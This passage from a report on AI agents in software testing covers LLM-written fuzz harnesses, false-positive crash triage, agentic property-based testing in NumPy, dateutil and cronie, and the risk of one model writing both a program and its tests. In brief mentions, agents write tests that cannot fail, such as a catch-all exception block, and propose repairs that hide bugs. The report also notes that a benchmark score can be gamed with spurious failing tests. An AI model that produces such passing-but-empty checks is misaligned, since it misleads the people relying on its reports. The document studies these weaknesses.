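6. If the harness is at fault, or if it reaches too little code, other agents suggest changes and rewrite it. The loop then returns to step 3.

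The loop ends when it finds a real bug, when coverage stops growing, or after a set number of rounds.

Google (2023) first automated only the drafting and compiling of fuzzing harnesses. In 2024 Google reported that the system had added coverage of more than 370,000 lines across 272 C and C++ projects and had found 26 new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed these projects for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google thinks the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. According to SC Media, the harnesses that found all 26 were written by code-bison, a model that is now long obsolete.

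In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz now passes some of its crashes to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The service covers memory faults in C and C++ projects. It checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. During the beta phase, Google's engineers also read the patches.

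Other researchers have measured worse results for the harnesses. *FuzzAgent* (2026) compares them with the projects' own harnesses on 20 libraries. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses reached more code in seven libraries, but only half as much overall and about a twentieth as much in OpenSSL. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OSS-Fuzz-Gen 100 functions and got 64 working harnesses. Both groups were presenting rival systems, so they had some reason to find fault. Sheng and colleagues' own system, QuartetFuzz, produced 96 working harnesses with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on average these covered as much code as the human-written ones. The shortfall therefore seems to come from how OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses its model.

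### Crashes that are the harness's fault

LibRaw is a library that opens the raw image files from digital cameras. One of its internal functions, `crxDecodePlane`, expects a data structure that describes an image, including how many tiles the image has and where in memory they are. Other parts of LibRaw fill in that structure beforehand. Amusuo and colleagues show a harness for this function that amounts to the following:

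```
plane  = a whole number from 0 to 3
buffer = up to 2,048 random bytes
crxDecodePlane(buffer, plane)
```

The function treats the random bytes as an image description, takes a meaningless memory address from them and crashes trying to read from it. If every real caller fills in the structure properly, no camera file can cause this crash, and it is a false alarm.

OSS-Fuzz-Gen is prone to such crashes because it calls functions deep inside a program, which skips the checks that outer functions make on their input. A harness that starts from public entry points raises fewer false alarms but has trouble reaching the deeper code.

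Amusuo and colleagues measured the problem by running the system on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten attempts at each. It produced 5,080 crashes, and its own triage classified 71% of them as caused by the harness. They then added two agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Before the harness is written, the function analyser reads the function and its callers and writes down what a valid call requires, such as a plane number smaller than the number of planes in the image. With these rules, the share of harnesses that met every requirement rose from 39% to 63%. But the number of crashes fell by only about 5%, to 4,835. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 16 happened in functions that the agent had not analysed.

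After triage, the crash validator examines the crashes attributed to the program. It traces the chain of callers back to the program's entry points and judges whether any real input could cause the crash. It rejected 1,696 of 2,785 such crashes, or 61%. One of these was in FlexBuffers, a data format, where a function reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. The validator rejected it because the project's own command-line tool always checks the size first, but another program that called the function without that check would still crash.

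Amusuo and colleagues manually checked 20 of the validator's analyses and found only ten reliable. They also ran it three times on each of 200 crashes. It gave the same result all three times for 137 crashes, and classified only six of those as real bugs. A filter this strict saves maintainers a lot of work, but it may also discard real bugs, and the experiment does not show how many.

A harness costs less than a dollar in model fees, so the main burden is the attention maintainers must give to the reports. Sheng and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to offer AI-written harnesses. More than half never replied, and a tenth refused. Those who answered worried mainly about false reports, which they had received in large numbers from earlier automated tools. QuartetFuzz is designed to catch harness faults before it reports a bug. It found 81 crashes across 23 projects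 and attributed 44 of them to its own harnesses. The remaining 37, plus five bugs from later runs, led to 42 reports, two of which maintainers had rejected by the time of publication.

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, has automated the whole routine. Its *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, a research prototype in which ordinary Python code controls the workflow and calls a language model for set tasks, such as writing a harness or assessing a crash. In the three weeks to 12 May, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded over 100,000 crashes. Merging duplicates left 696, of which fuzzlab classed 550 as real and 141 as false. Its false-alarm rate of 20% is far better than 71%, but the model classified the crashes itself, so the 550 are not confirmed bugs.

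Some of the bugs were certainly real. One might have let a program inside an Oracle VirtualBox virtual machine break out into the host computer. Another was in ModSecurity, a firewall for websites, where a single web request with an empty parameter could freeze a server process. The same mistake appeared in three files that each check a different kind of identity number, so somebody had probably copied it from one to the next.

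### Harnesses that reach nothing

A false crash at least leads someone to check the harness. A harness that never reaches the code it should test produces no crashes, so its results look the same as those for a sound program.

Sheng and colleagues used their system to audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running. Experienced developers had written these, and some had run for years. The system flagged 53 as faulty, and maintainers have confirmed 45 of those so far. After repair, one harness for the image library OpenCV reached almost 11 times as much code. A harness for OpenSSL had called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the order was corrected, the fuzzer found a bug more than 25 years old, in which OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, read past the end of a buffer.

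AI-written harnesses fail in the same way. QuartetFuzz normally runs each new harness under a debugger, with a breakpoint on the target function, to check that execution reaches it. When Sheng and colleagues turned off this check and the related probes, 12 of the 100 harnesses compiled and ran without ever reaching their targets. The breakpoint check is simple enough to run on every generated harness before anyone relies on it.

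A fuzzer may also run a vulnerable line without finding the bug. In the small library cJSON, Google's system wrote a second harness for a function that a human-written harness already tested, and found a new vulnerability. Google's explanation is that line coverage does not record the settings and program states in which a line ran. In a more extreme case, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

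### A fuzzer for GPU compilers that nobody read

Lebar has worked on compilers for machine learning at Google, Waymo and OpenAI. In January 2026 he and OpenAI's Codex wrote a fuzzer for LLVM, the compiler framework that AMD's GPU compiler is built on. The work took him a few weeks, and the fuzzer found five bugs in one optimisation step. In mid-May he tried the same approach on ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, reports that within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and about 80 a week later. Some of these failures probably share a cause.

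Lebar had expected ptxas to be harder. NVIDIA does not publish its source code, so he could not fix each bug before looking for the next, and a fuzzer tends to keep finding the same bug. After every discovery, the agent rewrote the fuzzer to avoid the known bug. It also chose which GPU instructions to test, worked out which sequences of them had a defined result, and shrank each failing program, often for an hour or more. Lebar left the agent running in a loop overnight and never looked at the fuzzer's code. He attributes the difference from January to better models, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.2.

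The fuzzer was therefore also code that no one had read. This matters less than in a compiler, because anyone can check a reported miscompilation by running the short program that triggers it. However, the reports don't show which instructions the fuzzer never tried.

A second fuzzer, for AMD's compiler, found bugs at about the same rate. Like Csmith, it used differential testing, in this case between optimised and unoptimised versions of each random program. AMD had fixed five of the bugs by the time Lebar published. With Codex, he used about twice the weekly allowance of a $200-a-month subscription for both fuzzers together. With Claude Opus 4.7, which he paid for by use, a few days' work cost around $1,000.

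### Paying agents to read the code

When both fuzzers slowed down, Lebar asked Claude to start 50 agents at a time and have them read LLVM's source code for bugs. They reported one bug every four minutes in the AMD part of LLVM, where the fuzzer by then needed hours to find one, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary x86 processors. In a few hours, he spent more than $10,000 and had hundreds of plausible bugs.

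Lebar gives no cost per bug, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If $1,000 of fuzzing found about 40 miscompiled programs, each cost about $25. The agents produced hundreds of reports for $10,000, or between $10 and $100 each. The costs are of the same order, but every program from the fuzzer is demonstrably miscompiled, while the agents rely on judgement and are sometimes wrong. Lebar had examined only about 30 of the agents' reports, and he found them less severe on average.

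One of those 30 was worse than anything Lebar describes from the fuzzers. LLVM could turn an atomic store into two ordinary ones. An atomic store writes a value in a single step, so other parts of the program see either the old value or the new one. After the split, another part may read half of each. This would happen rarely and corrupt data without any error message. Lebar thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding the bug because it depends on timing. He also thinks it could easily cost a company more than $10,000. He writes that, given the budget, he would not bother with fuzzing again.

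Google draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Kilian and Ingram argue that AI scanners send maintainers too many false reports and that most projects can't afford continuous scanning with the strongest models, while OSS-Fuzz reports bugs with a false-positive rate near zero. That rate can only describe what reaches maintainers after filtering, because OSS-Fuzz-Gen produces many false crashes before then. Kilian and Ingram also have a stake in the comparison, since they run OSS-Fuzz.

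The evidence on the cost of checking is stronger. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines an AI search for Firefox vulnerabilities that produced about five reports for every one Mozilla accepted. If the models cost between $5,000 and $20,000, which is a guess, each accepted vulnerability cost $227 to $909 to find. Expert time to check the reports would add $255 to $2,545. The models' severity ratings don't remove much of this work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a review of 27 findings in which 14 had the wrong rating, 13 of them too high.

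Part of Google's argument may not hold for newer models. The day after Lebar published, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which filtered out minor bugs much better in his first trials. He estimated that finding each serious bug with it cost perhaps a fifth of what he had paid before, with very large error bars. For now, it probably makes sense to fuzz first, as he happened to do, because fuzzing is cheap and demonstrates each bug it finds, and then to pay for a model to read the code where the stakes justify it. Lebar could only fuzz ptxas, because its source is closed.

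### Wrong answers that crash nothing

Lebar's fuzzers could catch wrong answers because they compared outputs. Most harnesses on OSS-Fuzz don't compare outputs and would have missed the wrong infusion rate. Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments counted only crashes. They note that fuzzing research generally leaves it to a program's owners to write assertions in the code that state what else the program should do.

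The automated systems also choose their targets with crashes in mind. QuartetFuzz gives each function a danger score, which counts the memory operations within its reach and gives less weight to distant ones:

danger(f) = Σ unsafe(g) / d(f, g)

Here g ranges over the functions that f can reach, unsafe(g) is the number of risky memory operations in g, and d is the number of calls between f and g. The system rejects functions that score zero. An infusion routine that only divides and multiplies would score zero, so QuartetFuzz would never write a harness for it, even if it calculated doses incorrectly.

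*Code-Augur* (2026) describes one way around this. An agent reads the program and adds invariants, statements that should always be true at a given point, and a fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks one. A broken invariant stops the run much as a crash would, and the agent traces the cause. This process found many of the vulnerabilities, but the agent found many others just by reading the program. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) relies more on reasoning. Its agents start from old bug reports and look for related faults. In about a month they found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates, in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Several were logic errors that ordinary fuzzing would probably have missed. The budget ran out when the agents had worked through less than a quarter of the old reports.

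### The rising price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of bugs a fuzzer finds grows with computing power, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, for example doubling it for every new bug.

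Their explanation is a matter of probability. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, then n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs that n inputs find is the sum over all bugs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has four bugs, triggered by one input in a million, one in ten million, one in a hundred million and one in a billion. At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer takes on average 17 minutes to find the first bug, just under three hours to find the second, 28 hours to find the third and 12 days to find the fourth. Ten machines would find all four in a tenth of the time, but they would take an average of 12 days to find a fifth bug triggered by one input in ten billion.

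The formula describes a fuzzer that picks inputs without feedback from earlier ones, but Böhme and Falk saw the same pattern with two coverage-guided fuzzers. They simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the times from recorded runs. Because they assumed that machines share discoveries without overhead, finding a new bug would take even more computing power in practice.

Their law applies to a fuzzer that stays the same, and a new harness changes the probabilities. A bug in code that no harness reaches has zero probability of being found, however many machines are used. This is why Google's system could find 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed heavily, just as YARPGen found new compiler bugs after Csmith had stopped finding them. With AI, a new harness can cost a dollar and find bugs that another million hours of fuzzing with the old one would not.

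A new fuzzer written by AI still finds bugs quickly at first and then slows down. Lebar's LLVM fuzzer slowed down after five bugs, and his two GPU fuzzers slowed down within weeks. Adding more harnesses also brings diminishing returns. QuartetFuzz ranks the parts of each project by danger and writes harnesses for the top five. On five projects where these harnesses had found bugs, Sheng and colleagues added harnesses for the next five parts of each, 25 in all, and found no new memory faults. Lebar's code-reading agents were still finding bugs at full speed when he stopped them after only a few hours, but his fuzzers had not slowed down that early either.

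## AI agents that write property tests for existing software

A test needs a property to detect wrong answers as well as crashes, and programmers find property-based tests hard to write. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis and found that more than a third concerned generators. Ghostwriter, an older tool that comes with Hypothesis, fills in test templates without AI. In the same study, it could fully produce only 18% of 203 hand-written tests.

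A language model can read a program's documentation and write the property, the generator and the oracle together. Researchers have mostly tried this on established programs that people wrote, including the numerical library NumPy, the database PostgreSQL and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Many businesses depend on these three, but none of the programs tested is a medical device or a flight computer.

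### A prompt with six steps

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built their agent as a single long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user names a Python file, module or function, and the agent works through a to-do list:

1. It establishes what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the source code and the documentation.
3. It proposes properties, and reads the code that calls the target to learn which inputs are normal.
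4. It writes a Hypothesis test for each of the most promising properties.
5. It runs the tests and judges every result.
6. It either reports a bug, with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the failure and sometimes a patch, or concludes that it found none.

The prompt lists patterns to look for, such as an operation and its inverse, or a fast and a simple version of the same function, and includes the warning "Do not make up properties that you merely think are true". If a generator cannot produce every valid input without also producing invalid ones, the agent should leave out some valid inputs. This reduces false alarms, but the agent will miss any bug that only the omitted inputs trigger.

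The fifth step also mainly prevents false alarms. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure repeats, whether a real caller could pass that input, and whether the code was ever supposed to guarantee the property. If it decides that the alarm is false, it revises the test and runs it again. The agent is also supposed to check tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a run in which a test passed and the agent then noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in a block that caught every error. When it removed the block, the test failed and exposed a bug.

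### Negative waiting times in NumPy

One of the agent's targets was `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. This distribution describes, for example, how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level, so its values are always positive. The agent's test, slightly simplified, was:

```
@given(floats(1e8, 1e15), floats(0.1, 10))
def test_wald(mean, scale):
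    draws = wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
    assert min(draws) >= 0
```

Hypothesis found negative samples at a mean of 100,000,000 and a scale of about 1.1. Maaz and colleagues traced them to catastrophic cancellation, in which a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers and is left mostly with rounding error. NumPy started from a number z drawn from the ordinary bell curve. For a mean m and a scale s, it set y = mz² and calculated

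x = m + (m/2s) × (y − √(y² + 4sy))

With m = 100,000,000, s = 1 and z = 2, y is 400,000,000 and the square root is 400,000,001.999999995. At that size, the numbers a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format are about 0.00000006 apart, so it rounds the square root to 400,000,002. The bracket becomes exactly −2, multiplying by 50,000,000 gives −100,000,000, and x comes out as 0 instead of the correct 0.25. For a slightly different z, the rounding can be off by one more step, and x comes out near −3.

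The agent found a real bug but proposed a bad repair, replacing any negative sample with zero. Its own test allows zero, so it would have accepted both that repair and the 0 in the example above. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the formula to avoid the subtraction. NumPy's maintainers merged the patch and reported that the relative error fell by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

### Easter on a Friday

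The agent also tested `easter()`, a function in the python-dateutil library that returns the date of Easter by any of three methods. It proposed that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. For 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April, which Python calculates to be a Friday, and the Orthodox method returned 5 May. The agent reported both dates as bugs.

Both dates in the agent's output are correct and refer to the same Sunday. The Julian method gives the date in the old Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the modern one by 2480, so 19 April in the old calendar is 5 May in the modern one. Python's weekday function uses only the modern calendar, so it treated the Julian date as a modern one. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May, as it did in 2024. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but acknowledged that it was confusing.

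The agent's suggested fix was to raise an error whenever the date was not a Sunday in March or April. With that patch, the function would have raised an error instead of returning the correct date of Orthodox Easter in 2024. The test printed in the report could never have failed, because it catches every exception, including the one Python raises when an assertion fails. The evidence in the report comes from a separate script.

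In both cases the agent relied partly on general knowledge, which was enough to judge NumPy because the Wald distribution has one mathematical definition. But the date of Easter depends on the church and the calendar, and only python-dateutil's maintainers knew which combination each method was supposed to return.

### How many of the reports were right

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. They chose 15 from the standard library and 15 other well-known ones, then drew 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent tested 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports at a total cost of $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

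To estimate how many reports were right, the researchers had Opus 4.1 score them all and excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. Two researchers then reviewed 50 reports drawn at random from the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth a maintainer's time. Because they reviewed only 50 reports, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be from 30% to 58%. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, so even specialists find these reports hard to judge.

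The researchers then wrote a stricter scoring guide, which Opus 4.1 used to mark every report out of 15. They reviewed all 21 reports with full marks and found that 18 (86%) were valid and 17 (81%) were also worth reporting. The ranking helps people find the reports most likely to be worth reviewing, but most of the real bugs are further down the list. If 56% of the upper four-fifths of reports are valid, they contain about 440 real bugs, and only 18 of those are in the top 21 reports.

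Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, which is right only if the lowest-scoring fifth of bug reports were valid as often as the rest. If that fifth contained no valid bugs, the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes people's time. In a second phase, three paid experts spent an average of an hour on each high-priority bug, which probably cost far more than finding it. The researchers dropped any bug that even one expert doubted.

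They picked five bugs from the first phase to report to maintainers, who had merged three patches by the time of publication. One patch fixed a function from Amazon's cloud service that was supposed to split a table of data into pieces but returned the first piece over and over. The agent had noticed that putting the pieces back together did not restore the original table. Of the five reports, maintainers rejected only the Easter one.

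### Ten programs in five domains

Python functions are an easy target, because a test can call them directly with ordinary values. In October 2026 Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent on ten programs:

| Domain | Programs |
|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | JAX, PyTorch |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB |
| System software | OpenSSH, cronie |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang |
| Engines that run language models | vLLM, SGLang |

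The databases, compilers and system software take text in specific languages, such as queries or C programs, and a test has to start a server or process to reach them. Naziri and colleagues spent about half an hour per domain writing a harness with a language model's help. Each harness only runs the program and returns its output, so the agent still had to write every generator, property and oracle.

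The agent was compared with Proptest-AI, an earlier tool that gives a model the documentation of one function and asks for up to five properties, then for tests of them. It never runs the tests. Both tools wrote tests for the same 30 documented features of each program, once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model with public weights.

With Opus 5, each tool cost about $650. The agent wrote 2,352 tests and Proptest-AI wrote 6,853. The agent's tests reached more branches in seven of the ten programs, while Proptest-AI's reached 5% to 9% more in GCC, Clang and cronie. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent's tests reached more branches in all ten programs and cost $13 in total.

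Most of the failures were false alarms. Naziri and colleagues ran the finished Opus 5 tests for half an hour per program and examined 30 distinct failures from each tool. Nine of the agent's 30 (30%) were real, against four of Proptest-AI's. Maaz and colleagues found a higher rate, 56%, but they counted only failures that the agent had investigated and chosen to report, after the worst-scoring reports had been removed. The 30% covers any failure that occurred when the tests ran on new inputs. Scaled up, the two samples suggest that each tool's tests exposed between 100 and 400 real failures. A developer would probably have to read about three of the agent's failures to find a real one, and seven or eight of Proptest-AI's, although the samples are too small to be sure of the difference.

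### Wrong results that fuzzers miss

Three of the domains already have specialised fuzzers, so Naziri and colleagues ran those fuzzers and the agent's tests for 12 hours each on 20 processor cores. In GCC and Clang, MetaMut, a compiler fuzzer, reached the most code, and the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as much. In PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 85% as much code as SQLancer, a database fuzzer. These comparisons favour the fuzzers because they exercise the whole program, while the agent had written tests for only 30 features of each program. In PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests reached 1.1 times as much code as the better of two fuzzers.

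MetaMut also found 23 compiler crashes, while the agent's tests found only four, none of which MetaMut had found. But the agent was not looking for crashes. Naziri and colleagues sent maintainers 180 reports of bugs it found in a longer search across 742 features. Of those reports, 156 concerned wrong results and only 24 concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs.

One wrong result came from cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. In its weekday field, `*/2` means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in cronie's manual and compared the model's output with the times that cronie listed. For a period beginning on a Sunday, cronie wrongly included midnight on Monday. An ordinary fuzzer would have missed the error because nothing crashed. A similar fault in a weekly payment run would go unnoticed until money had gone out on the wrong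 day.

By the time of publication, maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports, rejected three and not yet answered 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 were duplicates that somebody else had also reported. Naziri and colleagues counted a duplicate only if the first public report came after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised it. The other 65 confirmed bugs were new and spread over all ten programs, and maintainers had fixed 23 of them. Most of the duplicates were in the two language-model engines, where many other people are also looking for bugs.

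Only three of the 112 answers were rejections, but the agent's failures had been filtered before they were reported. A second agent discarded failures it judged false, then a researcher read each remaining candidate and reproduced it on the newest version. Maintainers who receive an agent's unfiltered failures can expect a false-alarm rate closer to the 70% in the earlier sample.

### Behaviour that the output hides

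A property can be correct and documented but still almost impossible to check. For example, each line in a cronie file either sets a variable or schedules a job. The manual explains how to tell them apart, but cronie's output doesn't show how it interpreted a given line, so a test that checks only the output can't determine whether cronie followed the rule.

The agent got round this by using cronie's unrelated limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote 1,000 settings and put the line in question after them. Cronie would then report an error if it treated the line as another setting, or accept the file if it treated the line as a job. This worked only because the model happened to have information about the limit. Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, but did not try this. An execution trace is one such probe, since it could directly record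 how the program classified each line.

They also found a bug that the agent reported but its final test didn't catch. A PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, according to the agent's report, but the final test no longer generated such calls and so passed. A team that kept only the tests would have missed the bug.

### Scores on planted faults

Studies of real software can count the bugs an agent finds but not the ones it misses. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, divided into 100 problems. Each bug breaks a documented rule but leaves the library's existing tests passing, and ordinary random inputs rarely trigger most of them. To trigger the easiest bugs, the tester must work out at most one condition on the input. The middle level requires several conditions at once, and the hardest bugs appear only after a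 particular sequence of calls. An agent counts as finding a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once only that bug is fixed.

Eight models attempted every problem three times with each of two prompts. The first prompt asked for a test that exposes a fault. The second told the model to use Hypothesis, explained the common kinds of property and asked for at least five tests.

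| Model | Bugs found, open prompt | Bugs found, property prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-30B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The property prompt raised the share of bugs found by more than 20 percentage points for three models. Sonnet gained much less, and two models did worse, although DeepSeek's drop is within the margin of error. All eight models date from February 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The score does not account for false alarms, so a model could raise it by writing many tests that fail where there is no bug.

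The two prompts also led to different mistakes. With the open prompt, most of the failures that Jing and colleagues examined came from wrong assertions. With the property prompt, the fault was more often in the generator. In 31% of those cases, the agent had used `assume()`, a Hypothesis command that skips inputs which don't meet a condition, and had skipped the inputs that triggered the bug. In another 31%, it had chosen the wrong range. A test of `numpy.random.wald` that assumed a mean below 1,000 would also have excluded the inputs that trigger the bug, so it would have passed.

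The mistakes differ, so combining the prompts helps. With the property prompt, Sonnet reliably found 86.8% of the bugs, meaning it found each of them in at least two runs out of three. Adding the bugs it reliably found with the open prompt raised the share to 95.1%. All the models and prompts together missed only two bugs.

A unit test checks one chosen input against one expected answer. The best evidence on how property tests compare with unit tests comes from tests in existing Python projects. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran mutation testing on 40 projects and found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test.

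That figure is per test, and most projects have far more unit tests than property-based tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) quotes the totals from the same study. Of the 1,610 faults that the tests caught, unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed. The property-based tests were much more efficient per test but far from a replacement for unit tests.

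Ravi and Coblenz also found that 76% of the faults caught by property-based tests appeared within the first 20 inputs. Running a test for longer therefore does little to make up for a weak property or a generator that produces the wrong kinds of input.

### Where a property comes from

Naziri and colleagues traced a sample of 500 of the agent's tests back to their sources. The property came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from the program's code in 14%. For most of the rest, the source was something else, such as a standard, or could not be identified. The share from code was higher, at 38%, for the language-model engines, which were the newest of the programs.

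A test whose property is taken from the code may repeat the code's mistake. Canedo found an example in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft waiting to land flies an oval whose width should be twice its turning radius, and a test allowed the width to be off by up to 6%. When a planted fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the oval became 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning function, at the same wrong speed. After Canedo rewrote the test to use the published procedure, it caught eight more of the 46 faults planted in that part of the program.

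*PROGRESS* (2026) shows the same weakness on a larger scale. It evaluates properties that a model derives from a program's stated purpose, and compares them with tests from EvoSuite, an older tool whose tests record what the code currently does. EvoSuite's tests caught none of 562 planted bugs. However, 23% of the functions tested had at least one model-derived property that failed on the original code. These properties had to be discarded, though some may have correctly identified bugs that were already there.

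Documentation is a better source, but it can be too brief. In the mathematics library SymPy, the function `compare` is documented as returning "<" if a is less than b. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their agent concluded that x² should count as less than x³. But `compare` sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and all powers of x belong to the same class, so "=" was the correct answer. A mathematician who worked on SymPy would know this, but the sentence in the documentation doesn't explain it.

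An agent can avoid such mistakes by testing weaker properties, but then it misses bugs. Li and colleagues had three doctoral students check 20 tests from each of four tools. All 20 from Claude Code were valid, compared with 19 from the researchers' own agent and 13 from a model prompted without any agent. In a separate comparison, Claude Code's tests detected only 71% of the mutants, while those from the researchers' agent detected 78%. For each property, their agent writes a deliberately wrong program that satisfies it, then tightens the property until that program fails.

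This method makes a property stricter, but it cannot reveal what the program's developers intended. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a class called `LookupDict` in the web library requests. Its name contains "dict" and it builds on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary, and it did not. Someone had reported the same problem in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to behave like a dictionary. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code makes an unstated assumption, "only the library maintainers can decide" which property is correct.

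Maintainers sometimes keep code that contradicts its documentation. Li and colleagues reported 56 problems, of which maintainers confirmed 45. The maintainers resolved five by changing the documentation, because existing users depended on the code's behavior. For code that nobody has read, there may be nobody to ask, because the person who requested the program may never have considered the case that the test exposed.

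## When AI writes both the program and its tests

When one model writes both a program and its tests, it can misread the request once and put the same mistake into both. Suppose a request for an infusion routine mentions a dose, a concentration and a number of hours, and the model takes the dose to mean milligrams per hour instead of milligrams in total. It might write this routine and this property:

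```
def infusion_rate(dose_mg, mg_per_ml, hours):
    return dose_mg / mg_per_ml

@given(integers(1, 500), integers(1, 50), integers(1, 72))
def test_dose(dose, conc, hours):
    rate = infusion_rate(dose, conc, hours)
    assert abs(rate * conc - dose) <= 0.01 * dose
```

For a 50 mg dose at 5 mg/mL over 4 hours, the routine returns 10 mL/h instead of 2.5 mL/h, so the patient receives 200 mg. The test passes because it checks only that the rate times the concentration equals the dose (10 × 5 = 50), and it passes on every other input too. The test would also score well in mutation testing, because it fails when the division is replaced with a multiplication. A person who read the routine would probably notice that it never uses the hours.

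In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, Keefer (2026) describes a real case in which a model filled a gap in a request with its own assumption. Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, asked for a very fast solver for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible. The model chose an approximate method that takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. With bins of size 10 and items of 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, this method needs three bins, although two are enough (5 + 3 + 2 and 4 + 3 + 3). Keefer had wanted the fewest bins possible. A test that checked only that every item was in a bin and that no bin was too full would have passed. Keefer's property covers the missing requirement by comparing the fast solver with a slow reference version.

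### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are after it has seen a faulty program. Five models, mostly small ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining solution whose fault was hardest to expose. The model that wrote that solution then wrote unit tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

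The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty program, and 25% when the model started a fresh session and saw only the task description. Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. The model mostly followed the code even when it also had the correct requirement. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap either.

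Line coverage would not have revealed the problem, because both sets of tests ran about 97% of the lines. The tests written from the description caught more faults, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. The other tests more often reached a wrong answer but failed to recognise it as wrong.

Both sets of tests came from the same model, so the improvement came from hiding the program from the model, which takes a team almost no effort. The tests written without seeing the program still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked hard ones. Stronger models might do better, but the tasks were much smaller than most real programs.

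### Independent programs that fail together

A fresh session cannot remove every shared mistake, because two authors who never see each other's work may still get the same part of a problem wrong. Engineers of safety-critical systems faced this difficulty long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

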